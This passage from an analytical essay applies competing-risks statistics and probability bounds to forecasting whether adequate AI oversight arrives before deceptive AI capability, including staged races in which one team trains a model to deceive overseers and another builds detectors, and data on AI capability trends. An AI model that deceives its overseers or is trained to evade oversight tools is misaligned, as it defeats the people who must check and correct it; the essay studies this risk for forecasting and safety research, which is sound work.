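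They then assumed that, between two years, every latent time to death from cancer is multiplied by one factor, α, and every latent time to death from cardiovascular disease by another, β. If α is 1.10, cancer would take 10% longer to kill. They allowed any dependence between the two diseases, as long as it stays the same apart from this stretching. They treated all other causes of death as independent of both.

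For each pair of factors, a computer can use linear programming to check whether any joint distribution of the two latent times would reproduce the deaths in both years. The unknowns are the probabilities of the possible combinations of latent times. The pairs that pass form the bounds. The assumption helps because the same joint distribution must fit the deaths in both years, and many distributions that fit 1970 fail in 2000. The table gives the resulting cancer factors for 1970 to 2000.

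| Group | Cancer factor, assuming independence | Cancer factor, with the dependence left open |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.06 | 1.13–1.15 |
| White women | 1.09 | 1.20–1.21 |
| Black men | 1.00–1.03 | 1.07 |
| Black women | 1.00–1.03 | 1.16 |

Dropping the independence assumption at least doubled the estimated progress against cancer in every group. For white men, the factor for cardiovascular disease was about 1.39 with or without the assumption. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that dependence matters most for the smaller risk, because the larger risk removes so many of the people who might have died of the smaller one.

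The new conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that β is the same for everyone. In Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"*, the bounds without that assumption run from 0.65 to 2.12 for white men, so the time to death from cancer could have fallen to about two-thirds of what it was or more than doubled. The bounds for 1970 to 2000 exclude a factor of 1 only for white women, and then barely, at 1.002 to 1.698.

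The main bounds may also be too narrow. If the assumption were exactly true, some pair of factors would reproduce the records almost perfectly. In a version of the analysis that starts at age 40, the best pair for white men misses the recorded probabilities by a total of 0.037, while sampling error alone should produce a miss of at most about 0.001. The narrow range therefore contains only the factors that fit best. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney tried a looser standard of fit in the main analysis, the range for white men's cancer factor widened to 1.11–1.25, which still excludes the independence figure of 1.06. *Partially identifying competing risks models* (Kim, 2023) casts more doubt on the result. It applies a different method of calculating bounds to an extended version of the data and finds different patterns.

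Even with both factors in place, the study's bounds were wide for a world without one of the diseases. At the death rates of 2000, about 76% of white men who reached 45 survived past 75. If nobody died of cardiovascular disease, that share would be between 76% and 92%, according to the bounds. The effect of removing cardiovascular disease was estimated less precisely than the trend in cancer. A decision to hold back deceptive capability depends on the same kind of effect, that of removing a competing risk.

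### Using a bound that is too wide

The probability can lie anywhere within wide bounds, not just near the middle. In the running example, the midpoint of the five-year range is 0.52 and the true value is 0.39. Two quantities can also differ even when their bounds overlap. Peterson's bounds on cancer survival for 1970 and 2000 overlapped, but survival could still have improved a great deal between those years.

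Whether the bounds are narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a company will delay its strongest models for ten years only if that gives adequate oversight at least a 30% chance of arriving, and that the delay doesn't affect oversight research. Peterson's lower bound of 0.32 meets this threshold whatever the dependence, so the company can choose the delay. If it instead requires at least a 50% chance, the range from 0.32 to 0.95 leaves the decision open, and collecting more records of the same kind can't settle it.

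The company can then ask what dependence would change its decision. With a Clayton copula, the ten-year net probability stays above one half as long as tau is above about −0.22. The case for a delay would fail only if early deceptive capability were fairly strongly associated with late oversight, so that when two races were compared, the one with earlier oversight also had earlier deceptive capability less than 39% of the time. People can debate whether that is likely using what they know about shared computing power, racing and AI labour. A single figure such as 0.63 should come with the assumption that produced it, because the records are equally compatible with 0.40 and 0.91.

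## What extra data could reveal the dependence?

The Cox–Tsiatis theorem applies to records that contain only the date and type of each first arrival. Analysts can get around it if they also know how the races differed. Suppose researchers stage thousands of small races. In each race, one team builds a lie detector for an AI model while another trains that model to deceive. If the researchers vary the detector team's budget between races, the budget is a *covariate*, a recorded feature that may affect one or both arrival times.

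Covariates such as budget can reveal the dependence only with an assumption about how the two times differ between budget groups. The theorem still holds among races with the same budget, so without that assumption an analyst can fit each group with its own pair of independent times.

### Covariates with a proportional effect

Heckman and Honoré found the first general assumption of this kind in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989). In their main model, a covariate multiplies an event's hazard by the same factor at every time. The probability that oversight is later than s and deceptive capability later than t, in races with covariates x, is then

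K(e^(−φ₁(x)Z₁(s)), e^(−φ₂(x)Z₂(t))).

Z₁ and Z₂ describe how the two hazards add up over time in a reference race. The factors φ₁ and φ₂ give the effect of the covariates on each hazard, and K carries the dependence. Nobody has to specify the form of any of these functions. Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, outline the proof:

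1. Compare races with different covariates at the very start. Hardly any race has ended yet, so those still open are not a selected group, and the ratio of their cause-specific hazards gives φ₁ and φ₂.
2. Pick one date and find the share of races still open for every combination of φ₁ and φ₂. These shares trace out K.
3. Look at races in which φ₂ is close to zero, so that deceptive capability almost never arrives. They show the oversight time on its own, which gives Z₁. The same method gives Z₂.

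Comparing races with different budgets can give information about the dependence, as the invented hazards illustrate. Suppose the two times follow the Clayton copula with a Kendall's tau of 0.5, and a larger budget doubles the marginal hazard of oversight from 0.1 to 0.2. The cause-specific hazard of oversight is then twice as high in the well-funded races at the start, and 3.6 times as high after five years, because the mix of races still undecided differs between the two budgets. If the times were independent, the ratio would stay at 2.

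This result relies on the assumption of a constant factor. An analyst who thinks that money becomes more effective over time could explain the same drift without any dependence. Heckman and Honoré also cover *accelerated* models, in which a covariate stretches or compresses time instead of multiplying the hazard.

The theorem also requires the two factors to range from almost zero to extremely high values, in every combination. Heckman and Taber write that one covariate is enough if it affects the two events differently. But a single covariate can only move the pair of factors along a curve, so covering every combination takes at least two. Abbring and Van den Berg, in *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*, prove identification under weaker conditions when hidden differences between cases create the dependence.

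### Covariates that move one date each

An *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that a covariate has no effect on one of the latent times. Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023), in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, use two continuous covariates, each of which shifts the time of only one event. If the copula belongs to a known one-parameter Archimedean family, such as Clayton's, the records then determine the strength of the dependence. In simulated samples of 100,000 with a true tau of 0.20, most estimates fell between 0.21 and 0.24, but smaller samples gave very noisy or biased results.

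*Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* extends the idea to yes-or-no covariates, which are easier to arrange. Take small races with the same hazards and copula as before. Researchers give half of the oversight teams access to the model's internals, which triples their hazard from 0.1 to 0.3. They also give half of the deceiving teams less computing power, which halves theirs from 0.2 to 0.1. After five years, the shares of races in which neither event has happened are:

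| | Full computing power | Reduced computing power |
|---|---|---|
| No access to internals | 0.331 | 0.475 |
| Access to internals | 0.194 | 0.214 |

Every Archimedean copula has a function φ that turns the joint probability into a sum:

φ(share still open) = φ(net survival of oversight) + φ(net survival of capability).

"Net survival" here means the probability that an event has not happened yet if the other is prevented. Access changes only the oversight term, and computing power changes only the capability term. Access must therefore have the same effect on φ in both columns, which means that the two diagonals have equal sums:

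φ(0.331) + φ(0.214) = φ(0.194) + φ(0.475).

The analyst tries different values of τ until the sums match. For the Clayton copula, φ(s) is s^(−θ) − 1, where θ = 2τ/(1 − τ), and for independence it is −log s. The next table leaves out the −1 because it cancels.

| Assumed tau | Sum for 0.331 and 0.214 | Sum for 0.194 and 0.475 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
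| 0.75 | 11,100 | 18,600 |

The sums are equal only when tau is 0.5, its true value. The paper proves that the difference between them changes sign only once as tau increases, so no other value fits. However, both covariates must have some effect, because if access made no difference, the sums would match for every tau.

#### A test that can reject the assumptions

One table at one date gives only an estimate of tau. A second date provides a check, because the same tau must balance the table again. The types of the first arrivals provide another check. Given a value for tau, the copula-graphic calculation recovers the distribution of the oversight time separately for each column. Under the model, computing power does not affect oversight, so the two distributions must agree. If no tau passes all these checks, the analyst can reject the model.

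A rejection does not show which assumption is wrong. The exclusion may have failed, the copula may belong to another family, or the dependence may differ between the four groups.

Passing the test is even weaker evidence. By the Cox–Tsiatis theorem, independent times can reproduce the records in each of the four groups. If the times are independent, the hazard of oversight after five years among teams without access is 0.030 with full computing power and 0.061 with reduced computing power. The records are therefore equally compatible with an explanation in which the times are independent and the computing limit doubles the hazard of oversight by the fifth year. Only knowledge of how the races were run can rule out that explanation.

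The paper's simulations suggest how many races the method needs. With a true tau of 0.2, 8,000 races and the weakest covariates tried, the shares of open cases alone usefully narrowed the range of possible tau values in 36% of runs. Adding the type of each first event raised this to almost 100%, but with 2,000 races the figure was only 11%, even with the types included. Stronger covariates can make the results worse, because one type of event may almost disappear from some groups. With the strongest covariates and 2,000 races, the full test was unusable in every run.

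#### When only one exclusion holds

A weaker result holds when two covariates affect oversight but not deceptive capability. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) show in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* that the records then determine the ratio of the two covariates' effects on the oversight time, whatever the copula or the marginal distributions. Each covariate's effect on the share of open races is its effect on the oversight time multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on the copula. The factor is the same for both covariates, so it cancels in the ratio.

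Researchers could use this method to learn whether an extra month of access to model internals helps oversight more than an extra grant, but not how the two arrival times depend on each other. The method also needs thousands of cases. In simulations with 5,000 observations and a true ratio of 1, 90% of the estimates fell between about 0.73 and 1.23 when the dependence was weak, and between about 0.54 and 1.55 when it was strong.

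### Assuming the shape of the distributions

An analyst with no covariates can assume the shapes of the copula and both marginal distributions, which leaves only a few numbers to estimate. Czado and Van Keilegom (2021), in *Dependent censoring based on copulas*, prove that for many common shapes, records of first events determine those numbers, including the strength of the dependence. With the Frank copula, this holds if both times follow log-normal or Weibull distributions. Their theorem for the Clayton copula also requires one event to be vastly rarer than the other in the earliest moments. It does not cover the running example, because the ratio of two constant hazards never changes.

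Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter*, point out that the Gompertz distribution also fails Czado and Van Keilegom's condition. Its hazard grows exponentially, which a forecaster might well assume for AI capability. The paper also cites a proof that the dependence is identifiable if one of the two times has a constant hazard. That can't be true for every copula, because Bedford and Meilijson showed that assuming a constant hazard still leaves a range of possible values for that hazard.

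Even when a theorem applies, the usual estimates of the dependence are unstable. Zhang and colleagues try to stabilize them by drawing many resamples of the data and counting how many point to each of four ranges of tau.

The assumed shapes have to be quite specific. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* shows that knowing both marginal distributions exactly, and knowing that the copula is symmetric, is still not enough to determine the copula. First arrivals reveal the joint distribution only at points where its two time arguments are equal, and two symmetric copulas can agree at all of those points but differ elsewhere. Knowing that the copula belongs to a particular one-parameter family is often enough.

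### Repeated failures of a repaired system

Engineers can sometimes learn about dependence from a single machine, provided that it fails many times. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004), in *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks*, consider a machine that stops when either of two components fails. The failure rate of each component may depend on its own age and on the age of the other. They compare three ways of repairing it:

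- **Perfect repair** replaces both components after every failure. Their ages are then always equal, so the records cannot separate the effect of one age from that of the other.
- **Partial repair** replaces only the component that failed. The machine passes through many combinations of ages, and one long sequence of failures reveals both effects.
- **Minimal repair** gets the machine running again but leaves both components as old as they were. One sequence does not even reveal the overall failure rates, because the machine passes through each age only once.

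In Tsiatis's example, the hazard of oversight is 0.1 plus 0.02 for every year on the capability clock. If both clocks start together, an analyst could just as well attribute the increase to the oversight clock. Now suppose a partial repair restarted the oversight clock a year ago, while the capability clock has been running for six years. The hazard of oversight is then 0.22 if it depends on the capability clock and 0.12 if it depends on the oversight clock, so enough observations of such moments will show which clock is responsible.

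The proof requires the machine to keep returning to similar combinations of ages. Bedford and Lindqvist guarantee this by assuming that a component of any age has at least some minimum chance of failing soon after the other is replaced. Tsiatis's example does not meet this condition, but their simulations suggest that the method still works for it.

Repetition can also help if the dependence comes from a hidden pace, as it does when some pairs of teams work faster than others. Heckman and Taber describe a theorem by Honoré in which two observations of each case reveal how much the hidden pace varies, without covariates. If the pairs of teams that finish one race quickly also finish the next one quickly, pace is part of the explanation. The theorem assumes that a pair's pace stays the same, so it would not apply if teams learned from their first race. Abbring and Van den Berg extend their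 competing-risks result to such repeated observations.

### Candidate covariates for AI

#### Safety funding

A change in safety funding cannot serve as a covariate that moves only the oversight time, because the capability time is defined relative to the overseers an AI system faces. Funding that gives those overseers better tools, even if the tools are still inadequate, makes them harder to fool and so delays the capability time too. Researchers can avoid this problem in small races by testing every model against the same fixed panel of overseers.

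Funding may also move the capability time forward if developers train a model against the new tools, as Dung and Mai warned.

Donors and companies may spend more on safety because they see deceptive capability approaching. Heckman and Taber explain that the standard formulas hold only if a covariate that changes over time does not respond to the event in this way. A budget set in advance by lottery would meet this condition, unlike an emergency budget.

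#### Chip export controls

Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced AI chips, and they may affect oversight as well as capability. Oversight researchers need chips too, and they increasingly rely on AI systems to do part of their work. If controls slow AI progress, they also slow improvements in the systems these researchers use.

Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose reduced computing power in the small races also halves the hazard of oversight, from 0.1 to 0.05 without access to internals and from 0.3 to 0.15 with it. If the true tau is still 0.5, an analyst who keeps the exclusion and uses the shares still open after five years will calculate a tau of −0.86, mistaking a moderately strong positive dependence for a strong negative one.

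With enough races, the test would detect this mistake, because after two years no Clayton copula balances the table. But the analyst would still not know whether the exclusion or the copula was wrong.

When safety research relies on AI, any covariate that slows AI in general also affects the oversight time. As AI systems take over more of the research, it becomes harder to find a covariate that affects only the capability time. The result of Shih and colleagues would still hold, because it does not need such a covariate.

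#### Access to model internals

Access to internals is the best candidate of the three. It helps interpretability researchers directly, and a company can grant it without building a stronger model. It still fails the exclusion if the researchers' discoveries help the company improve its models, or if the company trains models against the resulting tools. Organisers of small races could keep each oversight team's findings from the deceiving team until the race is over, but this would be hard in the wider world, where researchers publish their findings and move between companies.

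#### Successive generations of models

The history of AI doesn't meet the condition for partial repair, although successive generations of models and repeated updates to oversight tools make it look a little like that of a repaired machine. Partial repair would require the side that has just succeeded to start again from scratch while the other side carried on. But new models build on their predecessors, and overseers keep what they learned from earlier tools.

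The process is closer to minimal repair, in which both clocks keep running and no combination of ages recurs. A single sequence is least informative in that case. There have also been only a few generations, whereas the proof for partial repair relies on an unlimited sequence.

### Small races and the single world

| Design | Small, repeated races | The single world |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates with proportional effects | Difficult, because some races need hazards close to zero and others need extremely high ones | Not feasible, because there is only one combination of covariates at any time |
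| Exclusion restrictions | Feasible with several thousand races, if the organisers isolate the two teams | Not feasible, because one race can fill only one cell of the two-by-two table |
| Assumed shapes | Feasible, and researchers can check a shape by letting one team work alone | Not feasible, because a single first arrival cannot determine the numbers |
| Partial repair | Feasible if the successful team starts again with new members | Not feasible, because neither side starts again |
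| Two races by the same teams | Feasible if the teams learn little from the first race | Not feasible, because there is no second race |

Treating each AI company as a separate race would not supply the missing data. There are only a few leading companies, and they share research, staff and suppliers. If one develops adequate oversight tools, the others can copy those tools.

In small races, researchers can observe both arrival times by keeping both teams working after the first arrival without telling either team what has happened. They might record, for example, that the model fooled the overseers in week three and the detector succeeded in week seven. With many such pairs of times, they can estimate the dependence directly and may not need any of these theorems. The theorems matter when a race has to stop at the first arrival, or when the first arrival changes what the other team does.

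Applying the answer to the real world requires another assumption. To make an exclusion hold, the organisers would give every oversight team the same AI assistant and keep it from improving during the race. But improving assistants are one of the main reasons to expect the real dates to depend on each other, so the measured tau would omit their effect. Researchers could estimate that effect with a second set of races in which the assistants improve along with the models. The exclusion would fail in those races, so researchers would have to let both teams finish.

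## What do two separate timeline forecasts say about which comes first?

Forecasters usually have one distribution for when oversight arrives and another for when deceptive capability arrives, but no joint distribution describing how the two dates are related. The two separate distributions limit the probability that oversight comes first, but often only to a wide range. Peterson's bounds address the reverse problem, in which records of first arrivals show how often each event comes first but leave the separate distributions uncertain.

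As before, X is the oversight time and Y is the capability time. Let F(t) be the probability that oversight has arrived by date t, and G(t) the probability that deceptive capability has. The oversight curve is the graph of F, and the capability curve is the graph of G.

### Bounds from the two curves

Pick any date t. If oversight has arrived by then and deceptive capability hasn't, oversight came first. The probability of that combination is at least F(t) − G(t), because deceptive capability has arrived in only a share G(t) of all futures and so cannot be present in more than that share of the futures that have oversight. The argument works at every date, so the forecaster can use the date with the largest difference:

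P(X < Y) ≥ the largest value of F(t) − G(t), or 0 if the difference is never positive.

The same argument with the events swapped limits the probability from above:

P(X < Y) ≤ 1 − the largest value of G(t) − F(t), or 1 if the difference is never positive.

The running example uses invented hazards of 0.1 a year for oversight and 0.2 a year for deceptive capability. The capability curve is higher at every date, so the lower bound on the probability that oversight comes first is 0. The gap between the curves is widest after 6.9 years, when deceptive capability has arrived with probability 0.75 and oversight with probability 0.50. The probability that deceptive capability has arrived by then and oversight hasn't is therefore at least 0.25, so the probability that oversight comes first is at most 0.75.

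Under the same two forecasts, the probability that oversight comes first can be as low as 0 or as high as 0.75. It is 0 if oversight always takes exactly twice as long as deceptive capability. This leaves both forecasts unchanged, because doubling a wait with a hazard of 0.2 gives a wait with a hazard of 0.1. The probability is 0.75 if the earliest three-quarters of the oversight dates are paired, in order, with the latest three-quarters of the capability dates. For example, oversight at 2.9 years is paired with deceptive capability at 3.5, and oversight at 12 years with deceptive capability at 15. In the remaining quarter of futures, deceptive capability arrives within 1.4 years and oversight takes more than 13.9.

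If oversight needs a head start, the forecaster can move the oversight curve later by that amount and repeat the calculation. With a required lead of two years, the upper bound on the probability that oversight arrives early enough falls from 0.75 to 0.63. If the two arrival times are assumed to be independent, the probability is 0.22.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked how much the distribution of a sum of two quantities can vary when the distribution of each quantity is fixed. Makarov (1981) answered with these bounds in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables*, and Ludger Rüschendorf found them independently. Williamson and Downs extended them in 1990 to differences, which applies here because oversight comes first when the oversight time minus the capability time is negative.

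Medical statisticians use the same bounds because no patient can both take a drug and go without it. A trial shows how patients fare with the drug and how similar patients fare without it, but not how many individuals the drug harms. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) applied the bounds to an experiment that offered poor American families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. Adults' mental health improved on average, but the lower bound implied that at least 27% of participants were worse off for reasons other than a change in neighbourhood poverty.

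### Ties and limits that no forecast can reach

Later authors disagreed about whether some joint distribution always reaches the bounds. Zhang and Richardson (2025) resolved the disagreement in *Bounds on the distribution of a sum of two random variables* and corrected a widely used formula.

Suppose a forecaster gives the same smooth curve for both events. The difference between the curves is zero at every date, so the bounds on the probability that oversight arrives first are 0 and 1. The probability is 0 if the two events always happen at the same moment. It can be arbitrarily close to 1 if oversight arrives slightly ahead in almost every future and far behind in the rest, so 1 is the best possible upper bound. No joint distribution attains it, because if oversight always arrived first, the two curves would differ.

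The corrected formula matters more in practice, because many forecasts give only the calendar year. For example, a forecaster might give oversight a probability of 0.4 of arriving in 2030 and 0.6 in 2031, and deceptive capability 0.7 in 2030 and 0.3 in 2031. Oversight comes in an earlier year only if it arrives in 2030 and deceptive capability arrives in 2031, which has probability at most 0.3. Williamson and Downs's formula implies an upper bound of 0.7, because it allows ties to count as oversight coming first. The correction replaces F(t) in the upper bound with the probability that oversight arrived strictly before t. For 2030 that probability is 0, so the difference is 0.7 − 0 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

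### How dependence moves the answer

Given a joint distribution, the forecaster can calculate the first-arrival probability as before. Engineers use the same calculation to find the probability that the stress on a component stays below its strength, as *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) explains. Every row below uses the two curves from the running example.

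| Relationship between the two times | Probability that oversight comes first |
|---|---|
| Oversight always takes twice as long (lower bound) | 0 |
| Clayton copula, tau 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Independent | 0.33 |
| Tsiatis's negatively dependent example | 0.37 |
| The earlier one event, the later the other, without exception | 0.38 |
| The pairing that favours oversight most (upper bound) | 0.75 |

The upper bound requires an unusual mixture of futures. In most of them, the two dates rise together, with oversight arriving just before deceptive capability, but a block of futures breaks this pattern. The jump from 0.38 to 0.75 shows that the strongest negative dependence does not by itself produce the bound. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) lists conditions that exclude such mixtures. If the times are independent, or if an Archimedean copula such as Clayton's joins them, the event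 whose curve is higher at every date is at least as likely as the other to come first. Under either condition, the probability that oversight comes first in the running example is at most one half.

Bell curves make the effect of correlation easier to see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects oversight in 2032 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and deceptive capability in 2030 with a standard deviation of 3. If the two dates are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gap between them is also normal. Its mean is 2 years and its variance is

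4² + 3² − 2ρ × 4 × 3 = 25 − 24ρ.

Oversight comes first if the gap is below zero.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap, in years | Probability that oversight comes first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 6.6 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Correlation leaves the expected gap at two years but changes how much the gap varies. If both dates depend heavily on the pace of AI research, they tend to move earlier or later together. Most of that shared uncertainty cancels out in the gap, so oversight is less likely to overcome its two-year deficit. Negative correlation makes the gap vary more, which raises the chance that the later event comes first. *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme, 2026) shows that if the dates are jointly normal, the event with the earlier mean date is still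 more likely to come first at any correlation.

Positive dependence therefore makes the event that the forecaster expects earlier more likely to come first. If the means were reversed, with oversight expected in 2030 and deceptive capability in 2032, a correlation of 0.8 would raise the probability that oversight comes first from 0.66 to 0.80.

A shared pace can also have very little effect. De Santis, Malinovsky and Spizzichino (2019), in *Stochastic precedence and minima among dependent variables*, show that an unknown factor multiplying two constant hazards leaves the first-arrival probability unchanged. In the earlier example of slow and fast research, a forecaster who treated the dates as independent was off by only 0.02. Even when the pace is known, the wait for an event with a constant hazard varies a great deal, and the two events do not share that variation.

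*Worst-case bias of the independence assumption for functions of two ordinal variables* (Loginov, 2026) calculates the largest error that assuming independence can cause when the true copula is Gaussian, the kind that joins jointly normal dates. Applied to the probability that oversight arrives in an earlier year than deceptive capability, the result is an error of at most about |ρ| / 2π when the correlation ρ is small, or 1.6 percentage points for every 0.1 of correlation. A forecaster who is sure that the correlation is no more than 0.1 can ignore the correlation. At 0.8, the worst-case error is at least 15 points, close to the 14-point error for the bell curves above.

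These figures all assume a particular form of dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, warn that a correlation coefficient alone gives rather little information about how two quantities are related. If the forecaster keeps the two bell curves but drops the assumption that the dates are jointly normal, the first-arrival probability can be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.75.

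### Comparing medians and simulating the dates separately

A forecaster with two timelines is likely to compare the medians, or else to draw many random dates from each curve and count how often oversight is earlier. Both methods can point the wrong way. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | Oversight | Deceptive capability | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start to AI safety work, then steady progress | 2031 | 2032 | Oversight |
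| Early breakthrough in interpretability | 2029 | 2030 | Oversight |
| Companies race and neglect safety | 2033 | 2028 | Capability |

Oversight comes first in two of the three futures. However, the median date for oversight is 2031 and the median for deceptive capability is 2030, so comparing medians suggests that capability comes first. Simulating the dates separately pairs each of the three oversight dates with each of the three capability dates. Oversight is earlier in only three of the nine pairs, which gives it a one-third probability of coming first.

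Statisticians call this kind of reversal Hand's paradox. In a clinical trial, comparing a random treated patient with a random untreated one may favour the treatment even if most patients would do better without it. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that ruling out this conflict requires strong assumptions, such as that the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

Median arrival dates alone are compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 that oversight comes first. Suppose there is a 49% chance that oversight arrives in 2029 and deceptive capability in 2030, a 49% chance that oversight arrives in 2032 and deceptive capability in 2033, and a 2% chance that deceptive capability arrives in 2030 and oversight in 2032. The median is 2032 for oversight and 2030 for deceptive capability, yet oversight comes first 98% of the time.

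Running more simulations doesn't help if the two dates are drawn separately, because extra draws make the estimate more precise without correcting the error from ignoring dependence. Ferson and colleagues count the belief that analysts can safely ignore dependence among the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis. They add that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore it because they lack the data to model it. The remedy is to first draw the factors that affect both events, such as the pace of research and how hard companies race, and then draw both dates given those conditions.

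### Narrowing the bounds with scenarios

Forecasters who can't fully describe the dependence may still be able to describe a few scenarios. Suppose, again with invented rates, that companies are equally likely to race or to hold back and put the effort into safety. If they race, the hazard is 0.05 a year for oversight and 0.4 for deceptive capability. If they hold back, it is 0.2 for oversight and 0.05 for deceptive capability.

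| Curves used | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | 0 | 0.35 |
| Holding back only | 0.47 | 1 |
| Average of the two scenarios' bounds | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Bounds from the two averaged curves | 0 | 0.88 |

If the forecaster averages the curves across scenarios and publishes only the result, the bounds run from 0 to 0.88. Calculating bounds within each scenario and then averaging them halves the width, even though the dependence within each scenario is still unknown. Yan and colleagues prove that this method never gives wider bounds than averaging the curves first. The bounds are narrower here because averaging the curves loses the information that oversight comes late and deceptive capability comes early when companies race. The improvement depends on having the right scenarios and probabilities.

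### A coherence test

The bounds also provide a check on forecasters who state the first-arrival probability as well as their timelines. For a chosen date, let o be the stated probability that oversight has arrived by then, c the stated probability that deceptive capability has, and p the stated probability that oversight comes first. The three numbers are coherent only if

o − c ≤ p ≤ 1 − (c − o).

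Suppose a forecaster gives oversight a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, deceptive capability a 75% chance of arriving by then, and oversight a 90% chance of coming first. Given the first two forecasts, the chance that oversight comes first is at most 75%, so no joint distribution fits all three.

A bettor could make a certain profit from this forecaster. Suppose each bet pays $1 if its statement is true. The bettor sells the forecaster a bet on "oversight comes first" for $0.90 and one on "deceptive capability by 2035" for $0.75, then buys one on "oversight by 2035" for $0.50, which leaves $1.15. If both sold bets pay out, oversight must also have arrived by 2035, so the bettor collects $1 on the third. The bettor therefore owes at most $1 overall and gains at least $0.15. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores contradictions in AI models' forecasts with an arbitrage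 measure based on this kind of guaranteed profit.

The forecaster should repeat the test at every date with stated probabilities, because numbers that pass in 2030 may fail in 2035. With full curves, a computer can search a fine grid of dates, as *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) does for Makarov's bounds. If oversight may never arrive, its chance of coming first also can't exceed its chance of ever arriving. For example, a forecaster who gives adequate oversight a 40% chance of ever existing can give it at most a 40% chance of coming first.

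Small violations may only reflect rounding. If a forecaster rounds all three numbers to the nearest 0.05, each can be off by 0.025, so rounding alone can produce a violation of up to 0.075. The curves may also be wrong. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) derives wider bounds that allow for such errors.

The test rules out more values of p when the curves are further apart. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) observes that Makarov's bounds are often too wide to be informative, and in the running example every p up to 0.75 passes. But if the bell-curve forecaster expected oversight in 2040 instead of 2032, the upper bound would fall from 0.75 to 0.15, and the two timelines would nearly settle which comes first, whatever the dependence between them.

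When p is consistent with the two timelines, we can still infer something from it about how the forecaster thinks the dates are related. In the running example, a p of 0.20 means that the forecaster does not regard the dates as independent, and it would fit a belief that a common pace of research drives both. A p of 0.60 is coherent but much harder to defend, because even perfectly opposed dates give only 0.38. The forecaster would have to believe that oversight arrives ahead of deceptive capability in most futures and very late in many of the others. A forecaster who doesn't believe that should revise p or one of the timelines.

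## What data exist on the AI race, and how are they biased?

Forecasting whether oversight or deceptive capability arrives first requires evidence on both. Several series of measurements track capability, and some show progress speeding up in 2026. The evidence on oversight consists mostly of single assessments. Records of deception are also biased in favour of oversight, because they include only the deceptions that people detected.

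### Capability

#### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes the best-known series. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of many tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's *time horizon*. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

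METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times are consistently off. The doubling time would also be affected if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then be harder than they look. The analysis could not check for that.

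A test is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. The twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, came from a nearly saturated test. METR added much longer tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

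In the first half of 2026, METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Deceiving an overseer is probably closer to these open-ended tasks than to the software projects, so a forecaster who uses the time-horizon chart to date deceptive capability will tend to put it too early.

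The chart may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

#### The speed of research at Anthropic

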